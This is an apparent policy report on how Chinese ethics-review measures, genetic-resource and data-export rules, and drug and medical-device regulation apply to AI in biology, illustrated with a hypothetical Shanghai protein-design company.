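The industry ministry took over the AI side of ethics review. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), the ministry opened a consultation in August 2025 and issued the final text with other agencies on 20 March 2026. The measures took effect that day and were announced publicly in early April. The official English report, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls the document a guideline, but the Chinese title, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*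 (2026), uses *banfa*, the usual word for measures that institutions must follow.

The 2026 AI measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Unlike the CAC's generative AI measures, they apply while a model is still in the laboratory.

Institutions working on such AI must set up an AI ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that a draft required this only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final text dropped. Provinces and ministries can set up service centres that carry out reviews for others, which gives small firms an alternative. A centre may also carry out the outside experts' review, but it may not do both reviews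 of the same project.

The application must explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the developers will test the model, what products they expect to make and who will use them. The committee examines six matters:

- whether the research has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks
- whether the choice of training data and the design are fair
- whether the system is robust and users can control it, with plans for monitoring and emergencies
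- whether the developers disclose its purpose, logic and potential risks
- whether logs allow someone to trace what happened
- whether private data are safe

The ordinary procedure follows the 2023 one, with a 30-day limit, a quorum of five and yearly follow-up. It has three outcomes instead of four, because a committee can no longer approve a project on condition that it is changed. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the middle outcome as "approval after modification", but under the Chinese text the committee reviews the project again after modification. An applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the committee finds good grounds for the appeal, it has seven to decide again.

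Two committee members can decide cases that carry no more than everyday risk. Emergency reviews should take 72 hours. If the project also needs outside experts, the committee should finish its part within the first 36 hours.

The penalties again come from separate laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that mishandled patients' data could face a fine of up to 50 million yuan under the personal information law. If it handled the data properly but skipped the ethics review, only the milder sanctions of the scientific progress law would clearly apply.

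### Comparing the two lists

The 2026 measures have their own list of three kinds of AI project for expert re-examination. As printed in China Electronics News, an industry newspaper, the items have the same wording as the last three on the 2023 list, so the industry ministry adopted the existing AI items without adding any.

| Activity on the 2023 list | Also on the 2026 list? | Would it cover a biological design tool? |
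|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of new species with a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment | No | Only if the research goes on to make an organism |
| Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses that then develop in an animal's womb | No | No |
| Basic research that changes the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos | No | No, even if an AI proposed the change |
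| Clinical research using implanted brain-computer interfaces for neurological or psychiatric disease | No | No |
| Human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health | Yes | No |
| Algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking | Yes | No |
| Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks | Yes | Only if the system also runs experiments with little human control |

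A protein-design model fits none of the items, since a protein is not a species and the model makes no decisions about anyone's safety. A genome-design model comes closer, because it could output the complete genome of a new virus, and someone could argue that designing one is part of "research on the synthesis of new species". But the item applies only to work with a "major" effect, and under Article 5 of the 2023 measures the institution's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list. A committee could reasonably conclude that a genome sequence has no such effect until someone builds the virus.

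The last item may be more relevant, because an AI agent that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on dangerous microbes is arguably a highly autonomous decision system in a setting with health risks. The wording does not exclude an automated laboratory, though the drafters were probably thinking of self-driving cars and medical devices.

Article 26 of the 2026 measures may also exempt general-purpose models from expert re-examination. It waives this step for projects already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided that those procedures cover ethics. A public chatbot that can answer questions about viruses would usually go through the CAC's filing, so outside experts might never examine it.

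Biological design tools therefore fall under ordinary review at most, by a committee inside the institution that built them.

### Who reviews a project that is both AI and biology?

Neither set of measures deals with projects that combine AI and biology. The 2023 measures call for scientists with a relevant background on the committee, and the 2026 measures call for experts in AI and its applications. A protein company could satisfy both with one committee, if biology counts as one of the "applications". But an AI company that trains a genome model could lawfully form a committee of engineers, a lawyer and an ethicist, without a virologist. Any committee may invite outside advisers, but they have no vote.

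Above the institution, the science ministry coordinates ethics supervision, the industry ministry leads on AI, and the health commission helped write the separate measures on medical research. Under Article 35 of the 2026 measures, another ministry's special rules take priority if they are consistent with the spirit of the measures, and the 2023 text applies to any question the measures leave open. This settles conflicts between rules but does not create a joint review. A project that fell under both the item on new species and the item on autonomous systems might need review by two panels, unless the province combined them.

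Local governments can fill some of this gap. Chongqing's December 2024 guide to ethics review adds the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities that need review.

### The Shanghai company applies

The company works in two of the named fields and trains on genetic sequences from patients, so it almost certainly needs a committee. It can appoint seven people, at least one of them from outside the company, or ask a service centre to do the review. Shanghai may soon have such centres. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot in May in the provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones, and Shanghai has had a zone since 2019.

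The company needs an ethics review before training begins because it uses patient data. It has to show where the samples came from and what the patients agreed to. It cannot easily claim the exemption for anonymised data, because it hopes to sell a drug. Under the science ministry's May 2026 guideline on human genetic data, summarised in Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research*, researchers should also use no more data than they need.

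The company submits the AI application at the same stage, and one committee can handle both applications. The company describes the model, the public databases, the tests and the intended use in drug discovery. It must also assess the ethical risks that the technology's "expected application", here a medicine, may bring. Article 12 does not require it to consider how someone else might use the model, for instance to redesign a toxin. A careful committee could raise the question when it weighs risks against benefits, but one that applied the six criteria literally might not.

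After approval, ordering DNA and testing proteins in cells need no new application if the plan covered them. Animal studies do need review, and the committee checks whether the company could replace the animals, use fewer or reduce their suffering. If the drug reaches patients, the rules for clinical trials apply. For new biomedical techniques other than conventional drugs, such as some gene therapies, rules in force since May 2026 require both academic and ethics review before the first patient is treated, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026).

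The committee can best influence the release of the model's weights when the company applies, because the application must state how results will be published. The committee could ask the company to remove certain capabilities before release or to share the weights only with known researchers. If the company later decides on open release, it must report the change, and the committee can reassess the risk. Once the weights are online, the committee can stop the company's own project but has no power over anyone who has downloaded the model.

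### Guidance on genome editing and other subjects

The measures set out how committees make decisions, and guidelines on particular subjects help them work out what to decide. In February 2024 the science ministry published two such guidelines, one on brain-computer interfaces and one on mixing human and animal cells. The national committee's AI and life science subcommittees wrote them for researchers' reference.

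The medical ethics subcommittee issued the genome editing guideline on 8 July 2024 (Wang, 2024, *Ethical Guideline for Human Genome Editing Research Issued*). Its strictest passage covers the work for which He Jiankui went to prison, clinical research that edits the human germline and so makes changes that children can inherit. The guideline describes such research as irresponsible and "not allowed" at present. Researchers may consider it only once its benefits, risks and alternatives are understood, its safety and effectiveness are settled, society broadly agrees, and strict evaluation and supervision are in place.

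The guideline lets scientists edit eggs, sperm and embryos in the laboratory if they justify the need for them, but they must never use them to start a pregnancy. Scientists may test edits to ordinary body cells in patients only to treat or prevent disease, and must first compare the method with existing drugs and other gene therapies. They must also watch for accidental changes to the germline. The guideline forbids changes for non-medical purposes.

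The Criminal Law punishes the implantation of edited embryos, outside experts examine basic research on them, and the guideline advises on both. The guideline does not mention AI, but this matters little when a model only proposes an edit, because the same limits apply to the scientist who makes the edit.

Work on microbes and proteins has no equivalent. As of October 2026, China seems to have issued no national ethics guideline on synthetic biology or on AI in the life sciences. Committees reviewing a design tool can consult general principles and TC260's non-binding guidelines on AI ethics, but they have no guideline specific to such tools.

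### Do the committees work?

There is little public evidence of whether ethics committees exercise judgement. The most obvious sign would be how many projects they refuse, but outsiders cannot calculate this. The 2023 measures require institutions to publish their review system and procedures but not their decisions, and annual reports go to the government's platform.

Official statements suggest that China's capacity for AI ethics review is at an early stage. One task of the May 2026 pilot is to help institutions set up ethics committees, more than two years after those doing sensitive AI research were first required to have them. China Electronics News says that companies lack technical means, adequate standards and tools for governing AI ethics. Two institutes plan standards on how to assess risk and what skills reviewers need, according to AI Safety in China. *China Unveils First Trial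 AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs the industry ministry's expert committee on ethics, wants abstract principles turned into indicators that engineers can measure. Two years earlier, in *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考*, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) still hoped that ethics review would become a force for good conduct.

The committees' lack of independence is the more lasting problem. An institution appoints and funds its own committee and benefits from the projects the committee approves. The rules require only one outside member. Service centres are less tied to a single employer, but they will depend on the institutions that commission them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is exploring whether to open a centre. It is also one of the two institutes planning the standards, and it belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry.

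Ethics committees are still useful. They require a team to write down its risks before it starts, and follow-up gives someone the authority to stop the work. This helps most when honest researchers have overlooked something, and does little against someone who hides a project or forges the paperwork.

### Review or prohibition

China has chosen to prohibit very little of this research. The argument for reviewing it instead is that most of the work is useful, even though it is dual use. A ban on protein-design models would affect the Shanghai company first. Legislators could ban the implanting of edited embryos because it is a single, recognisable act with almost no accepted use, but training a model on protein sequences is harder to single out and has accepted uses. Reviewers can also change their decisions as knowledge improves, whereas a ban stays in place until someone repeals it.

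Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, quoted by Zhu, wants rules that tolerate careful innovation and accept failure. The genome editing guideline is more cautious. It asks researchers to balance the "proactionary" view, that work may begin unless clear evidence shows its risks exceed its benefits, with the "precautionary" view, that work may begin only with enough evidence that it will not do serious harm.

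The guideline favors precaution for the germline because an altered gene, once in the human population, is hard to remove and will not stay within one community or country. Published model weights are also hard to remove from circulation and will not stay within one community or country. The comparison has limits, since a model harms no one until somebody uses it and many published models will never help to cause harm. But if irreversibility justifies outside scrutiny of embryo research, it is also a reason to ask for such scrutiny before a company publishes a powerful genome-design model. Neither list includes the release of model weights.

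## Rules on human genetic material and data

An ethics committee will ask the Shanghai company where its patients' gene sequences came from. A separate set of rules determines whether the company may hold those sequences and whom it may show them to. Chinese ministries began writing these rules in 1998, long before protein-design models were trained.

The rules matter for AI because biological design tools depend on their training data. Anyone can download protein structures and genomes from public databases, so no single government controls much of that supply. Patient data, which link a person's genes to a disease and often to how well a treatment worked, are scarcer and held by hospitals. A government that decides who may collect, combine and export these data therefore has some control over who can train medical models on them.

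Chinese officials see the data as both an asset and a security risk. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces the first view to a 2016 State Council document that called health data "important foundational strategic resources". In January 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign organisations were using scientific cooperation as cover for taking sensitive data out of the country.

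The rules on human genetic resources cover only human material. They do not apply to virus sequences, which make up most of the training data for models that redesign viruses.

### From the 1998 measures to the 2023 rules

In the 1990s many Chinese scientists worried about foreign projects that took samples out of the country. The best-known was a Harvard-led study that collected blood from thousands of villagers in Anhui province. American regulators later found faults in how the study had obtained consent. In 1998 the science and health ministries issued interim measures that required approval for collecting human genetic material or sending it abroad.

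*《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）》亮点快评* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describes the 1998 measures as farsighted but dormant for years because no detailed rules followed. In 2015 the science ministry published a guide to applying for approval and began to enforce the measures. In October 2018 it made several penalties public, including one against a company that had shipped 5,165 samples of human serum out of China labelled as dog plasma.

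In 2019 the State Council replaced the measures with a regulation, which has a higher legal rank. The regulation bars foreign-controlled organisations from collecting or storing Chinese genetic resources in China and from sending them abroad. But it requires only a filing for international drug trials that seek marketing approval in China and export no samples. The Biosecurity Law then declared, for the first time, that the state has sovereignty over the country's human genetic resources. It also set the present fines, which are 500,000 to 5 million yuan for collecting without a required approval and 1 million to 10 million yuan for any collection by a foreign party. Both fines rise if the illegal gains reach 1 million yuan.

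The science ministry's implementing rules, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), loosened more than they tightened. They removed several kinds of data from their scope and raised the approval threshold for population studies from 500 people to 3,000. They were stricter about foreign influence, defining "actual control" broadly enough to include a veto right or a contract, and they listed the cases in which data need a security review. In its explanation of the rules, the ministry described the approach as firm control where control is needed and real relaxation elsewhere.

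The health commission took over from the science ministry on 1 May 2024. The 2023 rules still apply, and their references to the ministry now mean the commission.

### What counts as genetic information

China's rules treat samples, such as organs, tissues and cells, separately from the information derived from them. Under Article 2 of the 2023 rules, that information includes gene and genome data but excludes clinical data, medical images, protein data and metabolic data.

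The boundary of regulated data is less clear in practice. Peking University's operating guide for its own researchers, *北京大学人类遗传资源管理操作指南（试行）* (2025), adds data on gene activity, on chemical marks that regulate genes, and on tumour DNA circulating in the blood. It also counts details such as disease and ethnicity when they are linked to genetic data, although it repeats that clinical data are generally excluded. A hospital that sends a partner gene sequences linked to diagnoses would be unwise to assume the diagnoses are unregulated.

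The exclusion of protein data is the provision that matters most for protein models. A company that measures proteins in patients' blood still needs proper consent for the samples, but it can share the measurements with a foreign partner without reporting to the health commission. The 2023 rules do not settle whether a protein sequence that a computer has translated from a patient's gene is protein data or genetic information. The translation takes seconds, and the result still shows many rare mutations.

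Activities for medical treatment, blood donation, criminal investigation, doping tests and funerals follow other laws, according to the Peking University guide.

### Approval, filing and reporting

Everyone who collects, stores, uses or passes on genetic resources needs an ethics review and the donors' written consent. Further duties depend on the activity and, in some cases, on the number of people.

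| Activity | Trigger in the 2023 rules | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting for a large population study | More than 3,000 people | Approval |
| Collecting from an important family line or a special region | Any number | Approval |
| Storing samples as a platform for future research | Any number | Approval and a yearly report |
| International research cooperation | Any number | Approval |
| International trial for marketing approval in China, with no samples leaving the country | Any number | Filing before the trial starts |
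| Giving genetic information to a foreign party | Any number | Prior report and a backup copy |
| Giving exome or genome data to a foreign party | More than 500 people | Security review |

An important family line is one in which a hereditary disease or unusual trait appears in at least three generations, excluding common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A special region is an isolated or unusual environment whose long-term inhabitants have adapted physically to it. The rules expressly do not define these regions by whether they are ethnic minority areas. Trials for marketing approval do not need collection approval, however many patients take part.

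An organisation is a foreign party if foreigners hold at least half of its shares, votes or similar interests, or if they can control or significantly influence it through a smaller stake or an agreement. It may use Chinese genetic resources for research only together with a Chinese institution. The Chinese institution must take a real part in the work throughout, have full access to all records and data, and receive a backup. The two apply together, and the authority normally has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. Expert review does not count towards that limit.

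Sponsors often add exploratory research to a drug trial, such as sequencing patients to find out why some did not respond. Article 32 requires full approval for that research, even when the rest of the trial can use the simpler filing route. Companies would want such sequences to train models, so the filing route helps drug testing much more than it helps AI.

### Security review before data go abroad

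A Chinese owner of genetic information must report to the authority before giving a foreign party access to it. The owner must state the purpose, the recipient and the possible risks, and submit a copy of the data. Partners in an approved or filed project do not have to report before sharing data the project produces if their agreement already lets both sides use it.

The security review applies where the transfer could affect public health, national security or the public interest. Article 37 lists three specific cases: data on important family lines, data on special regions, and exome (the protein-coding part of the genome) or genome sequences from more than 500 people. A fourth case covers any other transfer that might have the same effect. Experts assess the transfer and the authority decides.

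These duties depend on who receives the data. A Shanghai hospital that gives 600 genomes to a foreign-controlled laboratory needs a security review, even if the files never leave the city.

### The draft of May 2026

The health commission published proposed changes to the implementing rules on 8 May 2026. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *China’s HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*, set out the main ones:

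- The threshold for approving large population studies would rise from 3,000 people to 10,000, with a ban on splitting a project to stay below it.
- Only the 50% ownership test would remain for foreign parties, so a veto right or a contract would no longer be enough.
- The commission would confirm filings for international trials on the same working day if no genetic information leaves the country.
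- Scientists could publish a paper or speak at a conference after submitting the data to the China National Center for Bioinformation. The present reporting procedure can take one to two weeks.

*Strategic Compliance* (2026), a note from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the draft "major regulatory relief". However, the draft refers to the "cross-border transfer" of genetic information without defining the term. Gu and colleagues point out that the CAC's guidance on data exports treats data stored in China as exported if someone abroad can query or download it. If the health commission adopted the same meaning, a foreign sponsor with remote access to the trial database would lose the fast route.

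The relief is also uneven for AI. Assembling a large Chinese dataset becomes easier, and companies with minority foreign investors can use one more easily. But Gu and colleagues describe no change to the 500-person threshold that triggers a security review, which is the relevant threshold for sending whole genomes abroad.

### Data law and the trained model

Three general statutes apply in addition to the rules on genetic material and data. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires operators of critical infrastructure, which can include large hospital systems, to keep important data in China. The other two are more relevant to training a model.

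The Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data as general, important or core. Important data are those whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. Thibaut considers a health dataset more likely to qualify if it is very large, combines genomes with clinical records, or is used to train AI in a strategic industry. The category is deliberately vague so that regulators can decide case by case. CAC provisions of March 2024 give companies some protection against this vagueness. A company applying to export data need not treat them as important unless an authority has notified it that they are or has published the designation.

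The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, protects individuals. It treats medical and biometric information as sensitive, so a company needs a specific purpose, a real need, strict safeguards and separate consent to handle it. A dataset can fall under both laws. Under the same CAC provisions, exporting sensitive information on 10,000 or more people in a year requires a security assessment by the CAC, as does any export of important data. Below 10,000 people, a standard contract with the recipient or a certification is usually enough.

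The two systems therefore treat the same data differently. Whole genomes from 2,000 patients are far below the CAC's threshold but well above the health commission's. A company that sent them to a laboratory in Boston would need the health commission's security review and a separate contract that satisfies the CAC.

It is uncertain whether these rules apply to a model trained on the data. The State Council regulation defines genetic information as data and other information produced by using human genetic material. Someone could argue that model weights fit this definition, since the company produced them from sequences that came from samples. But the 2023 rules give genes and genomes as their examples, and the security review involves counting the people whose sequences are in a file. Model weights contain no list of these people. The more natural reading is that the rules cover only the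 dataset.

Data security law leaves more room to extend controls on genetic data to models trained on it. Thibaut includes derived data, such as information mined from large amounts of personal data, among the types that can become important data. An official who wanted to stop the export of a model trained on a national genome collection could start by arguing that the model is derived data. So far the important data category has mainly concerned datasets, and a model is a less obvious case.

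Privacy law applies to weights only if they reveal something about an identifiable person. They can do so because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The risk is higher for a model trained on a few patients with rare mutations than for one trained on millions of public sequences. If a stranger could recover a patient's sequence from published weights, the company would have publicly disclosed genetic information without consent, report or review. Testing for memorisation before release is a sensible precaution, although the genetic resource rules do not require it.

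The CAC's generative AI measures also require training data from lawful sources, but only for services offered to the public.

### The May 2026 ethics guidelines

The science ministry issued ethical guidelines on human genetic data research on 25 May 2026, less than three weeks after the health commission's draft. The life sciences subcommittee of the national ethics committee wrote the text, *人体基因数据研究伦理指引* (2026), and is to revise it as needed. *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2026) quotes Cong Bin, who presented the revised Biosecurity Law to legislators in 2020, as calling the guidelines a step from "principled advocacy" to "refined guidance".

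The guidelines cover DNA sequences, gene activity data, genetic test results and chemical marks on DNA. They ask researchers to do the following, among other things:

- check that every dataset has a lawful and ethical source, and record when, where, how and with what consent they collected the samples they handled themselves
- keep data mining and analysis within what participants agreed to and the ethics committee approved
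- protect databases according to their risk, and give different users different levels of access
- consider the effects on relatives when a study reveals a hereditary risk
- prevent stigma and discrimination when they study ethnic minorities or isolated populations

The guidelines allow broad consent, in which a donor agrees to a general range of future research, and dynamic consent, in which the donor makes new choices as the research develops. Both must be lawful and pass ethics review. This is probably the most useful passage for AI, because a hospital that took a sample years ago could not have asked the donor about a model that did not yet exist.

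The genetic data guidelines never mention AI. The ministry's separate guidelines on AI in medical imaging, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), define both training data and the pre-training data used to teach a model general features. In the genetic data guidelines, training a model presumably counts as "data mining, analysis and application", the closest phrase in them, but that phrase does not cover all the problems training raises. For example, participants have a right to withdraw consent. A hospital can delete a withdrawn sequence from its database, but removing the sequence's influence from a finished model is much harder and may require retraining it. The guidelines do not explain how a committee should decide whether a company must do so.

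Observers disagree about how much the genetic data guidelines change. MLex's *China tightens oversight of human genetic data with new ethics guidelines* (2026), a trade press report, presents them as stricter regulation. Cisema, a consultancy that advises foreign companies in China, finds no new legal obligations in them in *China Strengthens Oversight of Human Genetic Data Through New Ethical Guidelines* (2026), but expects them to lead to closer questioning at ethics review. Cisema's reading fits the text better, since the guidelines mostly restate duties in existing law and carry no penalties.

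### The Shanghai company and its investors

Suppose a company wants to train an AI model on whole genomes and diagnoses from 2,000 patients at a Shanghai hospital. If it has only Chinese shareholders, it counts as a Chinese party. Because 2,000 people is below the threshold for collection approval, it would need that approval only if the patients came from an important family line or a special region. It would need ethics approval, written consent, and consent under privacy law that covers the use of sensitive data. If it kept leftover samples as a resource for future research, it would also need storage approval. It could train the model without asking the health commission for anything more.

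If the company publishes only the model's weights, it probably does not have to report to the commission, provided patients' sequences cannot be recovered from the weights. If it also publishes the 2,000 genomes to let others reproduce its results, it gives foreign users access to them, so the security review applies.

If an American fund buys 60% of the company before the project starts, the company becomes a foreign party and may no longer collect the samples itself. The hospital must collect them, and the two must apply for approval of an international research project in which the hospital's scientists take a real part. Giving the company any sequences the hospital already has from these patients requires a report, and a security review if there are more than 500 genomes, even though the company's office is nearby. The hospital gets full access to the project's data and records, which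 may not suit an investor who sees the training set as the company's main asset.

The draft would change how the rules treat a company in which a foreign investor holds a 30% stake and can veto the budget. The veto might be enough to make the company a foreign party under the 2023 rules, but under the draft the company would count as Chinese and could collect samples on the same terms as one with no foreign money. Gu and colleagues caution that officials might still take strong veto rights into account in individual cases.

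The 2023 rules do not address a company that trains a model on 2,000 genomes and later sells a majority stake to a foreign buyer. The company would then hold genomes that it could not lawfully have collected under its new owner. A careful buyer would ask the health commission about this before signing.

### Burden, data nationalism and privacy

Foreign companies complain mostly about delay. Morgan Lewis describes the transfer of samples and trial data as the most regulated bottleneck in licensing deals with Chinese partners. Reuters reported in April 2025 that China's data rules had also led major European research funders to pause. The rules make it hard for AI researchers to pool Chinese genomes with those from other countries. A model trained without Chinese genomes may work less well for Chinese patients, and a Chinese model trained only on domestic data may work less well for everyone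 else. Thibaut expects companies to respond with a "China-for-China" arrangement, building and running health AI inside the country separately from their global work.

Others object to the idea behind the rules. A critic quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *China rolls out legal protections on the genetic data of its citizens* (2022) compared China's view of genetic data to the slogan that data are the new oil. Pressure over genetic data comes from the public as well as officials. Wu and Sun (2025), in *基因信息应用中的伦理风险与治理路径*, report that many people in China criticised 26 institutions, including Fudan University, for publishing a reference set of genomes from 36 Chinese ethnic groups in *Nature*.

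Privacy is the strongest argument for the restrictions. A leaked genome cannot be changed like a password, and it also exposes the person's parents and children. Wu and Sun add the risk of discrimination, and they find that genetic data in China are scattered across institutions with weak controls. Another argument is that samples have been taken abroad, as in the cases of the Anhui villagers and the mislabelled serum, and the courts dealt with a smuggling case as recently as 2025. China is not alone in restricting such data. Since April 2025 the United States has restricted transfers to China of genomic data on more than 100 Americans, a lower threshold than the 500 in China's own rule.

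These replies justify parts of the regime better than the whole. Privacy explains consent, ethics review and secure storage, but not why majority-foreign-owned companies should face a ban when careless Chinese companies do not. The duty to give the government a copy of exported data reduces privacy. Past abuses explain the checks on exports, but domestic consent rules now cover much of what went wrong in Anhui. Security officials' main fear is that an enemy could use the data to design a weapon against Chinese people, a possibility Wu and Sun also mention. Such a weapon would be hard to target because populations differ genetically mostly in how common each variant is. The fear is therefore a weak basis for a threshold as low as 500 people.

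Thibaut recommends techniques that avoid moving the data. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends out only the changes to the model. This could let Chinese and foreign hospitals build a model together, but a foreign partner would still be using Chinese genetic resources and would need approval for the cooperation. It is also unsettled whether the model changes count as genetic information, as it is for finished weights.

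## Sector rules for AI in drugs, medical devices and new therapies

The health commission controls who may use Chinese genetic data, and in 2025 it was one of seven departments that issued a plan to spread AI through the drug industry. Several Chinese regulators both promote and restrict AI in biology, because the government sees it as an industry to build as well as a risk to contain. The government's support comes mostly through plans, which set targets for officials and do not bind companies. Its controls are binding rules on what reaches patients or farms, such as drugs, devices, treatments and crops.

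### Plans and targets

In May 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission published China's first five-year plan for the bioeconomy, which ran to 2025. Its priorities were medicine, farming, bio-based energy and materials, and biosecurity. AI had a supporting role, as one of the information technologies that drug developers should use at every stage, from choosing a target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) to clinical trials.

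AI became much more prominent in August 2025, when the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI throughout the economy. The opinions set targets of 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but none specifically for biology. They call for AI to develop together with biomanufacturing, which uses cells or enzymes to make chemicals, materials and food.

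The drug industry has its own digital plan for 2025 to 2030, which the industry ministry and six other departments released in April 2025. Wu Shaojie of Health News, a Chinese medical newspaper, lists its targets for 2027, which include:

- at least ten platforms for building large medical models and for trying out digital technology
- at least 100 highly automated drug and device factories
- at least 30 technical standards
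- at least 100 model examples of the technology in use

By 2030 almost all large drug companies should have made the change, according to the State Council's English summary. None of the numerical targets concerns the safety of biological design tools.

The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for "AI Plus" in every field, as AFPBB News' *政策の追い風で加速するAI創薬* reported in February 2026, and name biomanufacturing as a future source of growth. Two sector plans followed. The Korean article *차세대 항암제는 '틱톡' 만든 회사에서 나올 수 있다*, from OhmyNews, describes a health plan that would build high-quality datasets for the drug industry in key regions. The drug industry's new plan promotes AI that searches large biological datasets for drug targets and helps test drugs on organoids, miniature tissues grown in the lab. OhmyNews argues that the state is building data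 infrastructure for AI more than it is removing rules. The genetic resource rules support that reading, since officials are pooling within China the kind of data that those rules make hard to send abroad.

Local governments also have their own plans. Jiangsu province intends to open tools for molecular design and protein prediction to small companies. A government that runs such a platform could check who uses a protein-design model and for what, but it could not do so once the model's weights are public. In Beijing, the Changping District government's draft plan, *昌平区“人工智能+医药健康”产业发展实施方案（2025-2027年）*, aims for at least 25 certificates for AI devices in the highest risk class by 2027, and for at least ten new drugs developed with AI to be in clinical trials. Only the national drug regulator can issue those certificates, so the district can help companies apply but cannot decide the outcome.

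### When software is a medical device

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates both drugs and medical devices, and for devices it examines AI models directly. Under its 2021 guideline on AI medical software, a program is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans or heart traces. A program that handles only other information, such as symptoms a patient types in, is not a medical device.

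China puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices only file a record, while Class II devices need provincial approval and Class III devices need national approval. The class of an AI program depends on what it does and how well established its algorithm is. A new kind of algorithm that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is Class III. One that only measures or processes images for a doctor to interpret is Class II.

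Reviewers first covered deep learning in their 2019 review points, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, which describe it as a black-box algorithm driven by huge amounts of data and computing power. The reviewers therefore focused on data quality, whether the algorithm still works on new patients, and the risks in clinical use. In March 2022 the NMPA's device review centre extended this approach to AI devices in general. The 2022 guidance carries no penalty of its own, but makers have a strong reason to follow it because reviewers use it to decide whether to register a product.

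Under the guidance, makers should document how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, and keep the training, tuning and test data separate. A 2022 industry standard adds requirements for dataset documentation and quality, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析*. Beijing's draft guide for factory inspectors, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, would bar people who label data from also reviewing the labels or settling disputes about them.

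Manufacturers validate the model on data it has not seen and must show that it works under the conditions they claim. For software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, for example, they specify the scanner brands, radiation dose, image slice thickness, and patients' ages and regions.

A maker that changes the algorithm in an AI medical device normally needs approval before selling the new version. If it only retrains the same algorithm on more data, it needs approval when test performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount, even if the model has improved. The maker handles smaller updates through its own quality system. A device that kept learning from each hospital's patients would fit these rules badly, because it would have no fixed version for the regulator to approve.

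Supervision after approval is weaker. In *人工智能独立医用软件监管研究*, Zhang Jiannan, Li and colleagues (2022) identified algorithm changes, quality control and tracing faults as difficulties, and most of the improvements they recommended apply after a product goes on sale. Since then the NMPA has mainly added support, such as the measures it announced in July 2025 to help advanced devices reach the market, with AI devices among the priorities. A draft Medical Device Management Law would give all devices a single statutory framework, according to the legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025* (Chambers, 2025).

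A biological design tool falls outside all of this, because a device helps to diagnose or treat a particular patient.

### How the regulator reviews a drug found with AI

In September 2026 China announced that it had approved a pill for mild and moderate COVID-19 in adults, which Guangming Daily's *AI制药能改变创新药“三个十定律”吗* (2026) calls the country's first original drug developed with the help of AI. Westlake University, its partner laboratory and an affiliated company developed the drug. China.org.cn's *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026) reports that the project took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of clinical trials. A new drug usually takes about ten years.

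AI played a limited part in this. The team started with a physical collection of 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag. According to UDN's *3年半完成臨床試驗！陸首款AI輔助研發藥獲批上市 揭生醫產業新篇章*, AI models helped to set the conditions for screening the collection, and the screening produced more than 100 promising compounds. Another model, of the viral enzyme that the drug blocks, helped the scientists choose which ones to make and test, and the test results went back into the models. Much of the time saved may have been due to the urgency of the disease and the speed of the trials.

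The NMPA reviewed the pill under ordinary drug law. It granted conditional approval, which allows an urgently needed drug to be sold before all the usual evidence is complete and requires the company to supply the rest later. No drug regulation makes approval easier or harder for a candidate because an AI model proposed it. The State Council revised the drug law's implementing regulation in January 2026, and its opening articles support new drugs according to their clinical value.

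A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the NMPA's drug review centre its trial plan and its evidence on how it makes the drug and what the drug does in cells and animals. The company may start the trial if the centre raises no objection within 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs. After the trials, it applies for permission to sell the drug.

The company can choose whether to describe the discovery model in this evidence. Chambers found no rules specific to AI in drug development, but noted that general guidance applies when a company uses a model to support its application. Such a model, for example one used to choose a dose, must draw on credible data from trials, laboratory studies or the literature. The drug review centre's draft *Guiding Principles for Computerized Systems and Electronic Data in Drug Clinical Trials* (CDE, 2025) would require validation and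 audit trails for the computer systems that handle trial data.

The NMPA's main document on AI, *Implementation Opinions on "Artificial Intelligence + Drug Regulation"* (NMPA, 2026), is about the agency's own work. It sets out plans to use large models and AI agents in reviewing applications, inspecting factories and watching for side effects, with the basic system in place by 2030. Officials must check what the AI produces and keep records of the whole process. One sentence promises companies guidance on using AI in the drug industry.

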